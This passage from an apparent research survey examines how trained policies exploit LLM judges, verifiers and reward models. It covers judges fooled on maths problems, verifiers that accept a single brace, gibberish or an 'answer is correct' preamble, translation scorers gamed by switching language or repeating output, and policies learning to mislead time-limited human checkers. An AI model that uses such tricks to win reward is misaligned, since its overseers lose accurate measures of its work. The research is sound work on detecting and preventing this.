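A judge that objects to any old citation fails on the second, and one that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject appears nearby fails on the third. A judge got credit for catching an error only if it explained that the document had been replaced. In a pilot, the early-date answers showed that a 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every old citation regardless of date, though it would have looked excellent if judged only by the errors it caught.

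The judges saw summaries of both documents and, in most conditions, a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A lookup in the record would have caught all 48, so this result is weak evidence that the judges could work anything out from the documents. Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

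| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with more information, usually passing the answer without comment. The warning mostly fixed this for three of them, but their false alarms also returned. Of the 48 documents that had only been updated, GPT-5.5 flagged none when given the faulty record, 8 when also given the warning, and 8 when given the documents alone. The warning probably led it to ignore the record again, when ideally it would weigh the record against the documents.

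Given only the documents, Gemma caught 29 of 33 errors when the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when they differed. All the updated documents that any judge wrongly flagged also had near-identical titles. The judges seem to have treated similar titles as evidence that one document had replaced the other, which often works in this collection. These tests all used fixed texts, and nobody has trained a policy to see whether it would learn to cite replaced documents that the record misses.

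### The question put to the grader

A grader may have the knowledge to judge an output and still fail because the trainer asked for something else. In an example from Arunkumar's study of denied requests, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies them. A model's explanation gives the excess assets as the reason and cites the right regulation, but omits the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will still deny the application because of the home.

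Because the rules are programs, Arunkumar could compute exactly which explanations would help. In general, when several reasons apply, an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each to help. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others, which almost never happens in six of the seven rule systems.

Three language model judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness, but these ratings separated the explanations that would help from the rest with an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.62. Among explanations from the same model, the AUC was 0.51 to 0.55, so part of this weak signal came from telling better models from worse ones. When asked whether changing exactly the facts an explanation named would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97, Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, and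 Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

The first two judges could evidently work out the answer, but the correctness question did not require them to. Qwen3.8-27B improved much less, which suggests that a better question is not enough for that judge. Exact labels were necessary to tell these cases apart, because a judge returns a rating even when it cannot work out the outcome.

One question in a prompt can also affect the grader's answer to another. GPT-6 Luna's general quality rating had an AUC of 0.94 on a sample of 700 explanations, nearly as high as the outcome question's, when it came straight after the outcome question in the same prompt. When the rating was requested in a separate call, its AUC fell to 0.89. The trainer should therefore test the exact prompt that the training run will use.

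Lee and colleagues recommend fixing the question and threshold before training, and repeating the offline tests whenever the judge changes. When their commercial judge was updated, they rescored 4,324 responses for $0.14. The new version made 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, and the two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of items in every dataset.

### Whether these measurements predict hacking

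Wang compared offline measurements with what happened in training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge received a problem and a solution but no answer key, and the reward was the rescaled probability it assigned to the final answer being correct. The study used eight judges of different sizes and families, in 12 policy–judge pairs and 42 runs of 150 to 250 steps.

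Each judge kept the threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers before training. If $F_0$ is the false-acceptance rate before training and $F$ the rate at some later point, Wang's fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

$h$ is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Onset is the first step at which $h$ reaches 0.5 in two consecutive five-step windows (Wang also reports a threshold of 0.3). The plateau is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

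In the table, the "after" figure for false acceptance is the rate over those same steps. Accuracy and acceptance were measured before training and at step 150, on 200 problems held out from training.

| Policy | Judge | AUC before | False acceptance, before → after | Plateau | Accuracy | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.374 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
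| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.816 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.673 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.853 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.834 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
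| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.414 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 0.654 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.61 → 0.47 | not logged |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.802 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 |
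| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |

When the smaller policy was trained against a judge with an AUC of 0.740, its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09 while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.68 to 1.00. By the end, the judge accepted 99% of its wrong answers. With a judge whose AUC was 0.885, accuracy held steady and the share of wrong answers accepted stopped rising at about half. This was the best judge, but it still accepted wrong answers about three times as often as it had in its offline test.

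The wrong answers that the judge accepted looked ordinary. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. Among 220 such answers, the first error was usually a wrong plan (127) or an arithmetic slip (54). In all but one pair, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. A monitor for padding or strange text would not have caught them.

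Average accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting point in any pair. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the recipe with correct labels as the reward. On 500 problems, the larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were the reason it failed to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059). It may have been unable to learn much in 150 steps, so its lack of improvement under the judges is weak evidence that they were at fault. Its sharp falls in accuracy are stronger evidence, because its accuracy with correct labels was still 0.32 at step 150.

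Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. Wang checked four of these pairs at step 50 by comparing random samples with greedy answers, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. Random samples had become much more accurate, while greedy answers had barely changed. The policy was mostly giving its existing best answer more consistently, which could easily be mistaken for learning. It did the same in the early steps with correct labels.

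Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC before training and the plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is somewhat too narrow because pairs share judges and policies. The false-acceptance rate before training ranks the pairs about as well, with a correlation of 0.64 calculated from the figures in the table. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. AUC is therefore useful for comparing ordinary prompted judges, but two judges with nearly the same AUC can have different plateaus. With the larger policy, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B had AUCs of 0.697 and 0.702 but plateaus of 0.802 and 0.980.

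Wang also looked for a better predictor. Of eight candidates, the best on the first eight pairs was a measure of how steeply the chance of being correct rose with the judge's raw score. Its correlation with the plateau was 0.95, against 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed this choice and its predictions before training the smaller policy under three new judges. The new measure put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, with an average error of 0.188, while AUC ordered all three correctly, with an error of 0.095. The test was inconclusive, because a random predictor would order three judges perfectly one time in six, but it does show that a high correlation over eight pairs can weaken on new judges.

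### The judge's skill or the capability gap

The capability gap might instead matter most, so that a judge is safe as long as it is well ahead of the policy. Wang cites Kenton and colleagues, who found in 2026 that hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. If the gap decides the outcome, every stronger policy needs a stronger judge, whereas a good judge stays good as policies improve if the outcome depends on the judge's own skill.

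Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, and chose two comparisons in advance. In one, the gap was 2.40 for the 0.5B policy with Qwen2.5-3B as judge, and 1.49 for the 1.5B policy with Qwen2.5-7B as judge. The first policy fooled its judge after about 26 steps, against 90 for the second, and did so much more thoroughly. If the gap determined how long a judge lasts, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. The other comparison also contradicted the prediction.

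This counts against the gap account, but the study is inconclusive. For a given policy, Wang's gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale minus a constant, so the two explanations differ only in how they treat a change of policy, and the study had only two policies. Over all 12 pairs, the plateau correlated −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The timing of onset was not clearly correlated with either.

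More important, the design barely tests the situation the gap account describes. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (0.585 against 0.61). It also came from a different model family, and the judge it was compared with had already failed almost completely, which left little room for a worse result. The experiments used only small policies, one task and one prompt, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. People who need a grader that only partly understands the output are often training a policy that is better at the task than the grader, and for them this question is still open.

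### Accurate verifiers that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found a case where the offline results were misleading. Their graders had the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. A rule-based checker ran first, and a language model reviewed the answers it rejected.

One study used a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as the reviewer, then fine-tuned a copy on examples of correct verification. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the reviewer recognised from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 0.68 to 0.73. But the fine-tuned reviewer did worse in training. The policy trained with the original reviewer reached an average of 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with rules alone. The policy trained with the fine-tuned reviewer peaked at 55.6, and after about 450 iterations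 its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

The two results are compatible because Wang's judges had not been trained as graders. AUC and similar measures show how well a grader performs on the outputs in the test set. Fine-tuning on sensible attempts at mathematics can improve those scores without teaching the grader anything about how to judge an answer that is just a single brace.

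This suggests adding deliberately silly answers to the offline test. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds, including empty symbols, gibberish and a preamble asserting that the answer is correct. The original reviewer accepted such preambles 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0%. They also compared two published verifiers: General-verifier, which reasons in writing before its verdict, and xVerify-3B, which returns only a verdict. Both had a precision of 0.90 on ordinary answers, but General-verifier accepted 22.1% of the preambles, compared with 0.2% for xVerify-3B. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

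Such probes can show that a grader has a flaw, but not whether a policy will exploit it. The original reviewer accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, but the policy trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, which fits Lyu and colleagues' results. A stronger policy or a longer run might have found it.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

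The classic study of this kind is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and define the true reward. It labelled pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models. The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of that distance (measured as KL divergence), the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

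$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. The coefficient $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all the reward models, while $\beta$ changed smoothly with their size. A small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a lot. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d = 4.5$ and raises it to 1.79.

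Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimisation, whatever mix of size and data had produced that error, but they found only weak evidence for this. They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model and found nearly the same gap between apparent and true reward. This is another hint, though from only two sizes, that the policy's capability is not decisive.

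Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a distance of at most $K$ from the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible responses and $p$ is the share of those responses relevant to a given prompt. When data is the limiting factor, increasing $2pM$ from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. A formula of this shape closely fitted the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward.

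These laws describe graders trained on too little data from the true reward. A prompted judge that can't follow a calculation has a different deficiency, and Wang's policies showed no detectable initial rise in true performance. Training with such a judge may therefore not produce an early period of real improvement.

### A short pilot run

Offline tests can rule out bad graders and rank similar ones, but they don't show when reward hacking will start. *SimHack* (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and found that the policy's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict when hacking began. The timing also depended on the training recipe and on chance. More attempts per prompt, for example, made hacking start sooner. In Wang's study, three of four runs with the same policy, judge and settings reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 at steps 51, 88 and 90, and the fourth had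 not reached it by step 150.

A sensible last test is to do a pilot run under each candidate grader, with a few random seeds and a labelled set of held-out problems. Across Wang's 12 pairs, the fooled fraction typically reached 0.3 within 50 steps, so a pilot of 100 steps would usually have exposed the problem. A pilot of that length would have missed the failure of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which appeared only after about 450 iterations.

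## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little text available for training models. A grader that handles such a language poorly can still detect an answer's length and layout, and probably its names and numerals, but it often can't distinguish good content from bad.

In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score a safe and an unsafe reply to a request for lessons in hotwiring cars. The safe reply scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo, a language of north-east India, the unsafe reply scored higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one).

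They then translated three English datasets and measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better reply scores higher. Guessing gives 50%.

| Language | Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness and harm (HH-RLHF) | Long answers to questions (WebGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 50.3% | 51.7% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 61.0% | 45.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 59.3% | 48.9% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 50.1% | 53.2% |

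Accuracy in Santali ranges from below chance to 61% depending on the kind of question, so a passable result on one kind is weak evidence about another. Adding examples from larger Indian languages to the model's input raised its accuracy on the Santali safety pairs to 67.9%. The model could evidently do better than it did without the examples, but it still got about a third of the pairs wrong. Ghosal and colleagues did not use the model to train a policy, with or without the examples.

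Graders also lose accuracy in languages with plenty of text. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested existing graders on a translated benchmark. The reward model ArmoRM-8B scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 86.7%, 80.4% and 72.1% in the same languages. Translation errors may explain part of the drop. *mR3* (2025) points out that many models also reason poorly in low-resource languages, so letting a judge reason before its verdict may help less there than in English.

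### Higher scores for less familiar languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that graders tended to give higher scores in languages they knew less well. They used four reward models and four prompted judges to score questions and answers that professional translators had put into 22 languages besides English. The content was the same in every language, so the average scores should have been the same too. However, the judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81.

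One of these was the reward model that Ghosal and colleagues had tested. Its pairwise accuracy on safety questions was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues applied a single acceptance threshold to all languages, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. One bad answer, which went along with the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this kind of shift, because adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves their order unchanged.

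Uncertainty seems to be part of the cause, since scores were higher in languages where the underlying models assigned the text lower probability. Within a single language, though, lower-probability chat answers mostly scored lower. A policy would therefore probably gain more by switching languages than by writing strangely in the language of the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues warn that policies might learn to do that, but they did no training. How much a policy could gain depends on the algorithm. GRPO cancels any bonus that every answer to a prompt receives, so the inflated scores matter only when answers to the same prompt are in different languages. If seven answers repeat the bad English reply above and an eighth says the same thing in Ukrainian, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others about −0.35.

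It is unclear how far the trend extends to low-resource languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) counts none of these 23 languages as low-resource, so it added Kazakh to its own benchmark. In a language like Bodo, where the reward model can barely rank two replies, the average score it gives could be high or low.

### How often anyone checks the judge

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed papers in the main archive of language-processing research. Of the 650 that mentioned model judges, 33 used one as an evaluator in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of those 33, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or known labels in at least one language. Eight reported no such check, including three that used the judge on low-resource languages. The other two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself.

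The figure of 23 is generous because "at least one language" is often English. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Ten of the 33 papers used only GPT models as judges, so a blind spot shared by those models could have affected all ten.

The survey cites two studies that did check, and both found reasons for concern. Hada and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, and that this tendency was strongest in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. In 2025, Fu and Liu measured how consistent judges' verdicts were across 25 languages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

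These tests all use fixed texts, so they don't show what a policy learns in training. A judge whose scores are too high on average can still rank answers well enough to train on, and a judge that is no better than chance might only waste computing time. The clearest evidence of what a policy learns comes from translation.

### A translation scorer and its gaps

Translation models are usually trained on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with human translations, but many languages have very little of it. Liu and colleagues wanted to train on ordinary sentences in one language, so they could not use scorers that compare a translation with a human reference. That left quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation using only the source sentence.

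The scorer, MetricX, rates translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). It can work with or without a reference translation. For training, its input contained only the source and the translation, not the language the prompt had asked for.

The table shows scores for four bad translations of the same English sentence, about making gymnastics safe for athletes. The prompt asked for Chinese.

| Failure | Output | MetricX score |
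|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | The sentence in Korean | −2.36 |
| Untranslated paraphrase | The sentence reworded in English | −3.08 |
| Added content | A Chinese translation with an invented ending about athletes concentrating on training | −2.05 |
| Repeated translation | The same Chinese translation twice | −2.91 |

All four are in the top eighth of the scale. In another example, the prompt again asked for Chinese, but an English rewording of the English sentence scored −0.66, close to perfect. Liu and colleagues don't give MetricX scores for correct translations of these sentences, so the examples don't prove that the bad translations scored higher than correct ones. They do show that a policy could lose only a little reward by writing the bad ones.

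Repeating the translation exploits the scorer's hybrid design. When the output contains the translation twice, the scorer's input looks like a source, a translation and a reference, and the translation matches the "reference" exactly. In a preliminary experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct) learned to do this in 100% of its outputs. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B, never did. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The small model may already have been more prone to repeating itself, which would fit the finding by Lyu and colleagues that exploitation depends on how often a policy produces a trick as well as how often the grader accepts it. Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of an existing tendency to repeat.

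The larger models were still exposed to the other gaps. The main experiment trained LLaMAX3-8B with GRPO, sampling eight translations per sentence. The full training set had 254,000 sentences across 1,016 language directions (pairings of a source language with a target language). With MetricX as the only reward, the model ended up writing nearly all its translations in the wrong language.

Liu and colleagues deliberately chose directions in which the model was weak but not hopeless, which probably made the exploit more likely. A model that writes poor Xhosa but good Portuguese can raise its score slowly by improving its Xhosa or quickly by switching to Portuguese. The scorer did not reward the slower method more. The same pattern occurs in mathematics, where policies exploit graders mainly on problems they can't solve honestly.

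The average translation also shrank to 40 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 62 for the human references. Some of the decrease may be dropped content, but some may come from the change of language, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so average length is a poor measure of omission here.

### The repaired reward

Liu and colleagues kept MetricX and added two checks. The reward for a translation now works as follows.

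1. A tool called MaskLID looks for stretches of the output in another language and masks them.
2. A language identifier, GlotLID, which covers more than 1,600 languages, checks what remains. If it isn't in the requested language, the reward is −25 and the other scores don't count.
3. If the language is right, MetricX scores the translation between −25 and 0.
4. A word aligner links words in the source to words of similar meaning in the masked translation. The share of words that have a link, expressed as an F1 score between 0 and 1, is multiplied by 20 and added.

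For an output in the right language, this gives

$$r = \text{MetricX} + 20 \cdot F_1$$

The aligner uses a multilingual embedding model, which turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It links two words only if each is a good enough match for the other. With $L$ links, precision is $L$ divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall is $L$ divided by the number in the source. F1 combines the two, and here it simplifies to

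$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of words in the source and the translation.

If a source and its translation each have ten words, with six links between them, F1 is 12/20, or 0.6. If the policy adds ten invented words with no links, F1 falls to 12/30, or 0.4, which lowers the reward by 4 points. If it cuts the translation to five words and keeps only three links, F1 is 6/15, also 0.4. Padding and omission therefore both reduce the reward, whereas MetricX had barely penalized padding.

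Suppose MetricX gives −4 to the ten-word translation and −2 to a fluent version in the wrong language. Under MetricX alone, the wrong-language version scores 2 points higher. Under the new reward, it gets −25, while the translation in the right language gets −4 + 12 = 8.

The masking is there because a word copied unchanged from the source aligns perfectly with itself, so the aligner alone would reward the policy for leaving words untranslated. In early experiments, GlotLID was unreliable on text that mixed languages in this way. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different language identifier, which labelled 44% of texts as English when they wrapped Hindi content in an English frame. They had set a separate threshold for each language to correct for inflated Hindi scores, but the English threshold let through 75% of the mixed texts instead of the intended 50%. A policy can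 exploit a language check added to the reward just as it can exploit any other part of the grader.

The repair also works only if the policy sometimes translates into the right language. If all eight translations of a sentence are in the wrong language, they all receive the same −25, and GRPO learns nothing from them. This was rarely a problem for LLaMAX3-8B because about 92% of its translations were in the right language at the start.

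### What each part of the repair did

The table compares versions of LLaMAX3-8B. spBLEU counts the word fragments that a translation shares with a human reference. xCOMET is a neural scorer of the same general type as MetricX. Here it used references, and outputs in the wrong language received its lowest score. The last two columns are averages over translations from seven test languages.

| Reward in training | Wrong language | Mean length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
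|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

In the third row, the language check alone reduced wrong-language outputs to 3.96%. The resulting policy scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the one trained with the full reward, but lower on spBLEU than the model before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to over-translation. The check fixed the most obvious flaw in the reward but left the policy free to exploit another. xCOMET, a second neural scorer, did not detect the problem, so the fix would have looked successful to anyone using that metric alone.

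Changing the weight on word alignment produced the same disagreement. On a validation set, raising it from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but worsened the MetricX score from −4.38 to −5.27. At a weight of 25, all three measures were lower than at 20. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU, which follows a fixed rule, more than neural metrics, since training had optimised against a neural scorer. Their reasoning is sensible, but spBLEU rewards word-for-word overlap, and the alignment score pushes translations in that direction. Most of the improvement in spBLEU had already occurred at a weight of 5, where it was 18.32 and xCOMET was at its highest, so the case for 20 over 5 rests on a further 1.4 points of spBLEU.

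The language figures have a similar weakness. GlotLID identified languages in both the reward and the evaluation, so if it misidentified an output's language during training, it would make the same mistake in the evaluation.

More independent checks support the overall result. Gemini 3 Flash, judging with a reference translation in view, raised its average score from 57.25 for the starting model to 67.03 for the trained one, on a scale where 66 means a good translation with minor faults. Native speakers compared translations from the two models without knowing which was which:

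- From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, found no difference in 34%, and preferred the starting model in the remaining 24%.
- From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%.

That is good evidence of real improvement in two of the 1,414 directions tested. It doesn't show which weight is best, because the speakers saw output from only the starting model and the finished one.

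Training with the reward could not make up for a model's lack of ability in a language. For translations into Swahili, it raised LLaMAX3-8B's spBLEU from 13.21 to 17.15, but Qwen3-8B, which was much weaker in Swahili, only went from 1.29 to 3.35.

MetricX failed to detect the wrong language mainly because its input did not specify the target language, and a lightweight language identifier fixed this almost completely. Its tolerance of invented content is closer to a failure of understanding, and the aligner catches only errors that change the number of matching words. A translation that changes "before" to "after" could keep nearly all its links, and any loss of reward would then depend on MetricX. Liu and colleagues did not test for such errors, but a trainer who uses this kind of reward could test for them with a separate set of edited pairs for each target language.

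### An earlier suspicion of reward hacking

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained a general assistant, Aya 23 8B, on prompts in up to 23 languages. A reward model scored its answers, and the training method, RLOO, compares answers to the same prompt much as GRPO does. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. Ties were possible, so a trained model with a win rate below 50% could still be an improvement if it won more often than it lost.

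| Training prompts | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000, English only | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| 50,000, five languages | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 50,000, 23 languages | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| 230,000, 23 languages | 53.4% | 37.0% |

Adding four languages to English helped a lot, but expanding to 23 languages brought no further improvement. The largest run was the only one to deteriorate during training. Its best version came after half a pass through the data, while every other run was best at the end of its second pass. Dang and colleagues suggest that the policy had found languages and prompts on which the reward model was easier to exploit.

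They offer this as a possibility, but their results don't rule out other explanations. The largest run began to fail after 115,000 prompts, half a pass through its 230,000. The other runs ended after 100,000, two passes through 50,000, and might have failed too if they had continued. The run with 23 languages and 50,000 prompts showed no such decline, which suggests that the amount of training mattered at least as much as the number of languages. On a separate summarisation task, moving from five languages to 23 raised the win rate from 65.1% to 70.7%.

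The experiment lacks separate measurements for each language. If the reward had kept rising in Hindi, for example, while the quality of the Hindi answers fell, that would have been direct evidence of reward hacking. The reward model agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons across the languages, but the tests described above show that such agreement guarantees little once training starts.

### Reward models from another language

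If a reward model in the policy's own language has flaws that the policy can exploit, a reward model trained in a different language might be safer. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this, although the researchers were testing whether reward models could be reused for languages with no ratings of their own. They trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages, then used each one to improve policies in the others, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. This worked, and sometimes a reward model from another language produced a better policy than the native one, according to both human raters and two large language models.

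Their explanation is that a reward model accidentally learns to give higher scores to particular words. A Spanish policy can learn to use the Spanish words that a Spanish reward model happens to score highly, but it will rarely write the German words that a German one scores highly. To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from only the words in a summary. The words accounted for 65% of the variation when the reward model was scoring its own language and 63% when it was scoring another. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small.

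Hong and colleagues later found a simpler explanation for at least some cases, which is that reward models trained on English can be better judges of other languages than models trained on those languages. They trained reward models on the same preference data in English and in machine translations into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The English-trained models were more accurate in all four of the other languages. With one base model, average accuracy in Spanish was 79.3% for the English-trained version and 75.0% for the Spanish-trained one. The models judged fixed comparisons, with no policy searching for weaknesses, so resistance to exploitation can't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues argue that training on English does less damage to what the base model already knows about other languages. Errors in the translated training data could also have contributed.

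They then trained policies with a method that learns from a fixed set of scored answers. The English-trained reward model gave better results in three languages and tied in Chinese. Because the policy never received scores for new answers as it changed, it had little opportunity to learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. Using an English reward model is therefore reasonable to try, mostly because it may score answers more accurately. It is still uncertain whether it also stays reliable for longer under reinforcement learning, particularly in low-resource languages, which neither study covered well.

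### Open-ended writing

Rewards are unusually easy to repair in translation because an aligner can compare every output with its source sentence, and human references exist for testing even when they don't for training. An essay or a piece of medical advice in Santali has neither a source sentence nor a reference. Language identification would still work on such text and would probably stop a policy from drifting into Hindi, but word alignment needs a source sentence, and no other check that is as easy to run can replace it.

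Grading open-ended answers can also require cultural knowledge. The survey of multilingual judges cites Watts and colleagues, who found in 2024 that judges agreed less with people on answers involving culturally specific details. A judge could read Yorùbá fluently and still miss that a suggested wedding custom comes from another culture.

None of these studies trained a policy on open-ended writing in a language where its grader was close to chance and then had speakers of that language rate the results. The theory suggests that such training would reinforce whatever the grader can still detect, such as length, layout or a switch of language. The policy might still improve, because Dang and colleagues found that training in a few languages helped in 18 others it had not trained on. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by including a low-resource language in a training run, recording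 the language and length of every answer, and having native speakers rate the answers at several points.

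## People with a few minutes to check a passage or a program

People who know the language and the subject can still miss errors if they have only a few minutes for each answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on two tasks and paid people to check the outputs under a time limit. After training, the policies were hardly any more accurate, but people accepted far more of their wrong outputs. This is an early result on models with 7 billion parameters, and a later audit of the code changed what can be concluded from one of the two tasks.

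### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 if the output is correct. The human reward is 1 if a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward. If the imitation makes the same mistakes as people, a policy that exploits it may also fool people. This isn't guaranteed, because the policy never receives the evaluators' verdicts during training, and a trick that works on the imitation may look absurd to a person.

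In the first task, the policy answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. It chooses between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then writes an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the second task, the policy writes a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. The program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

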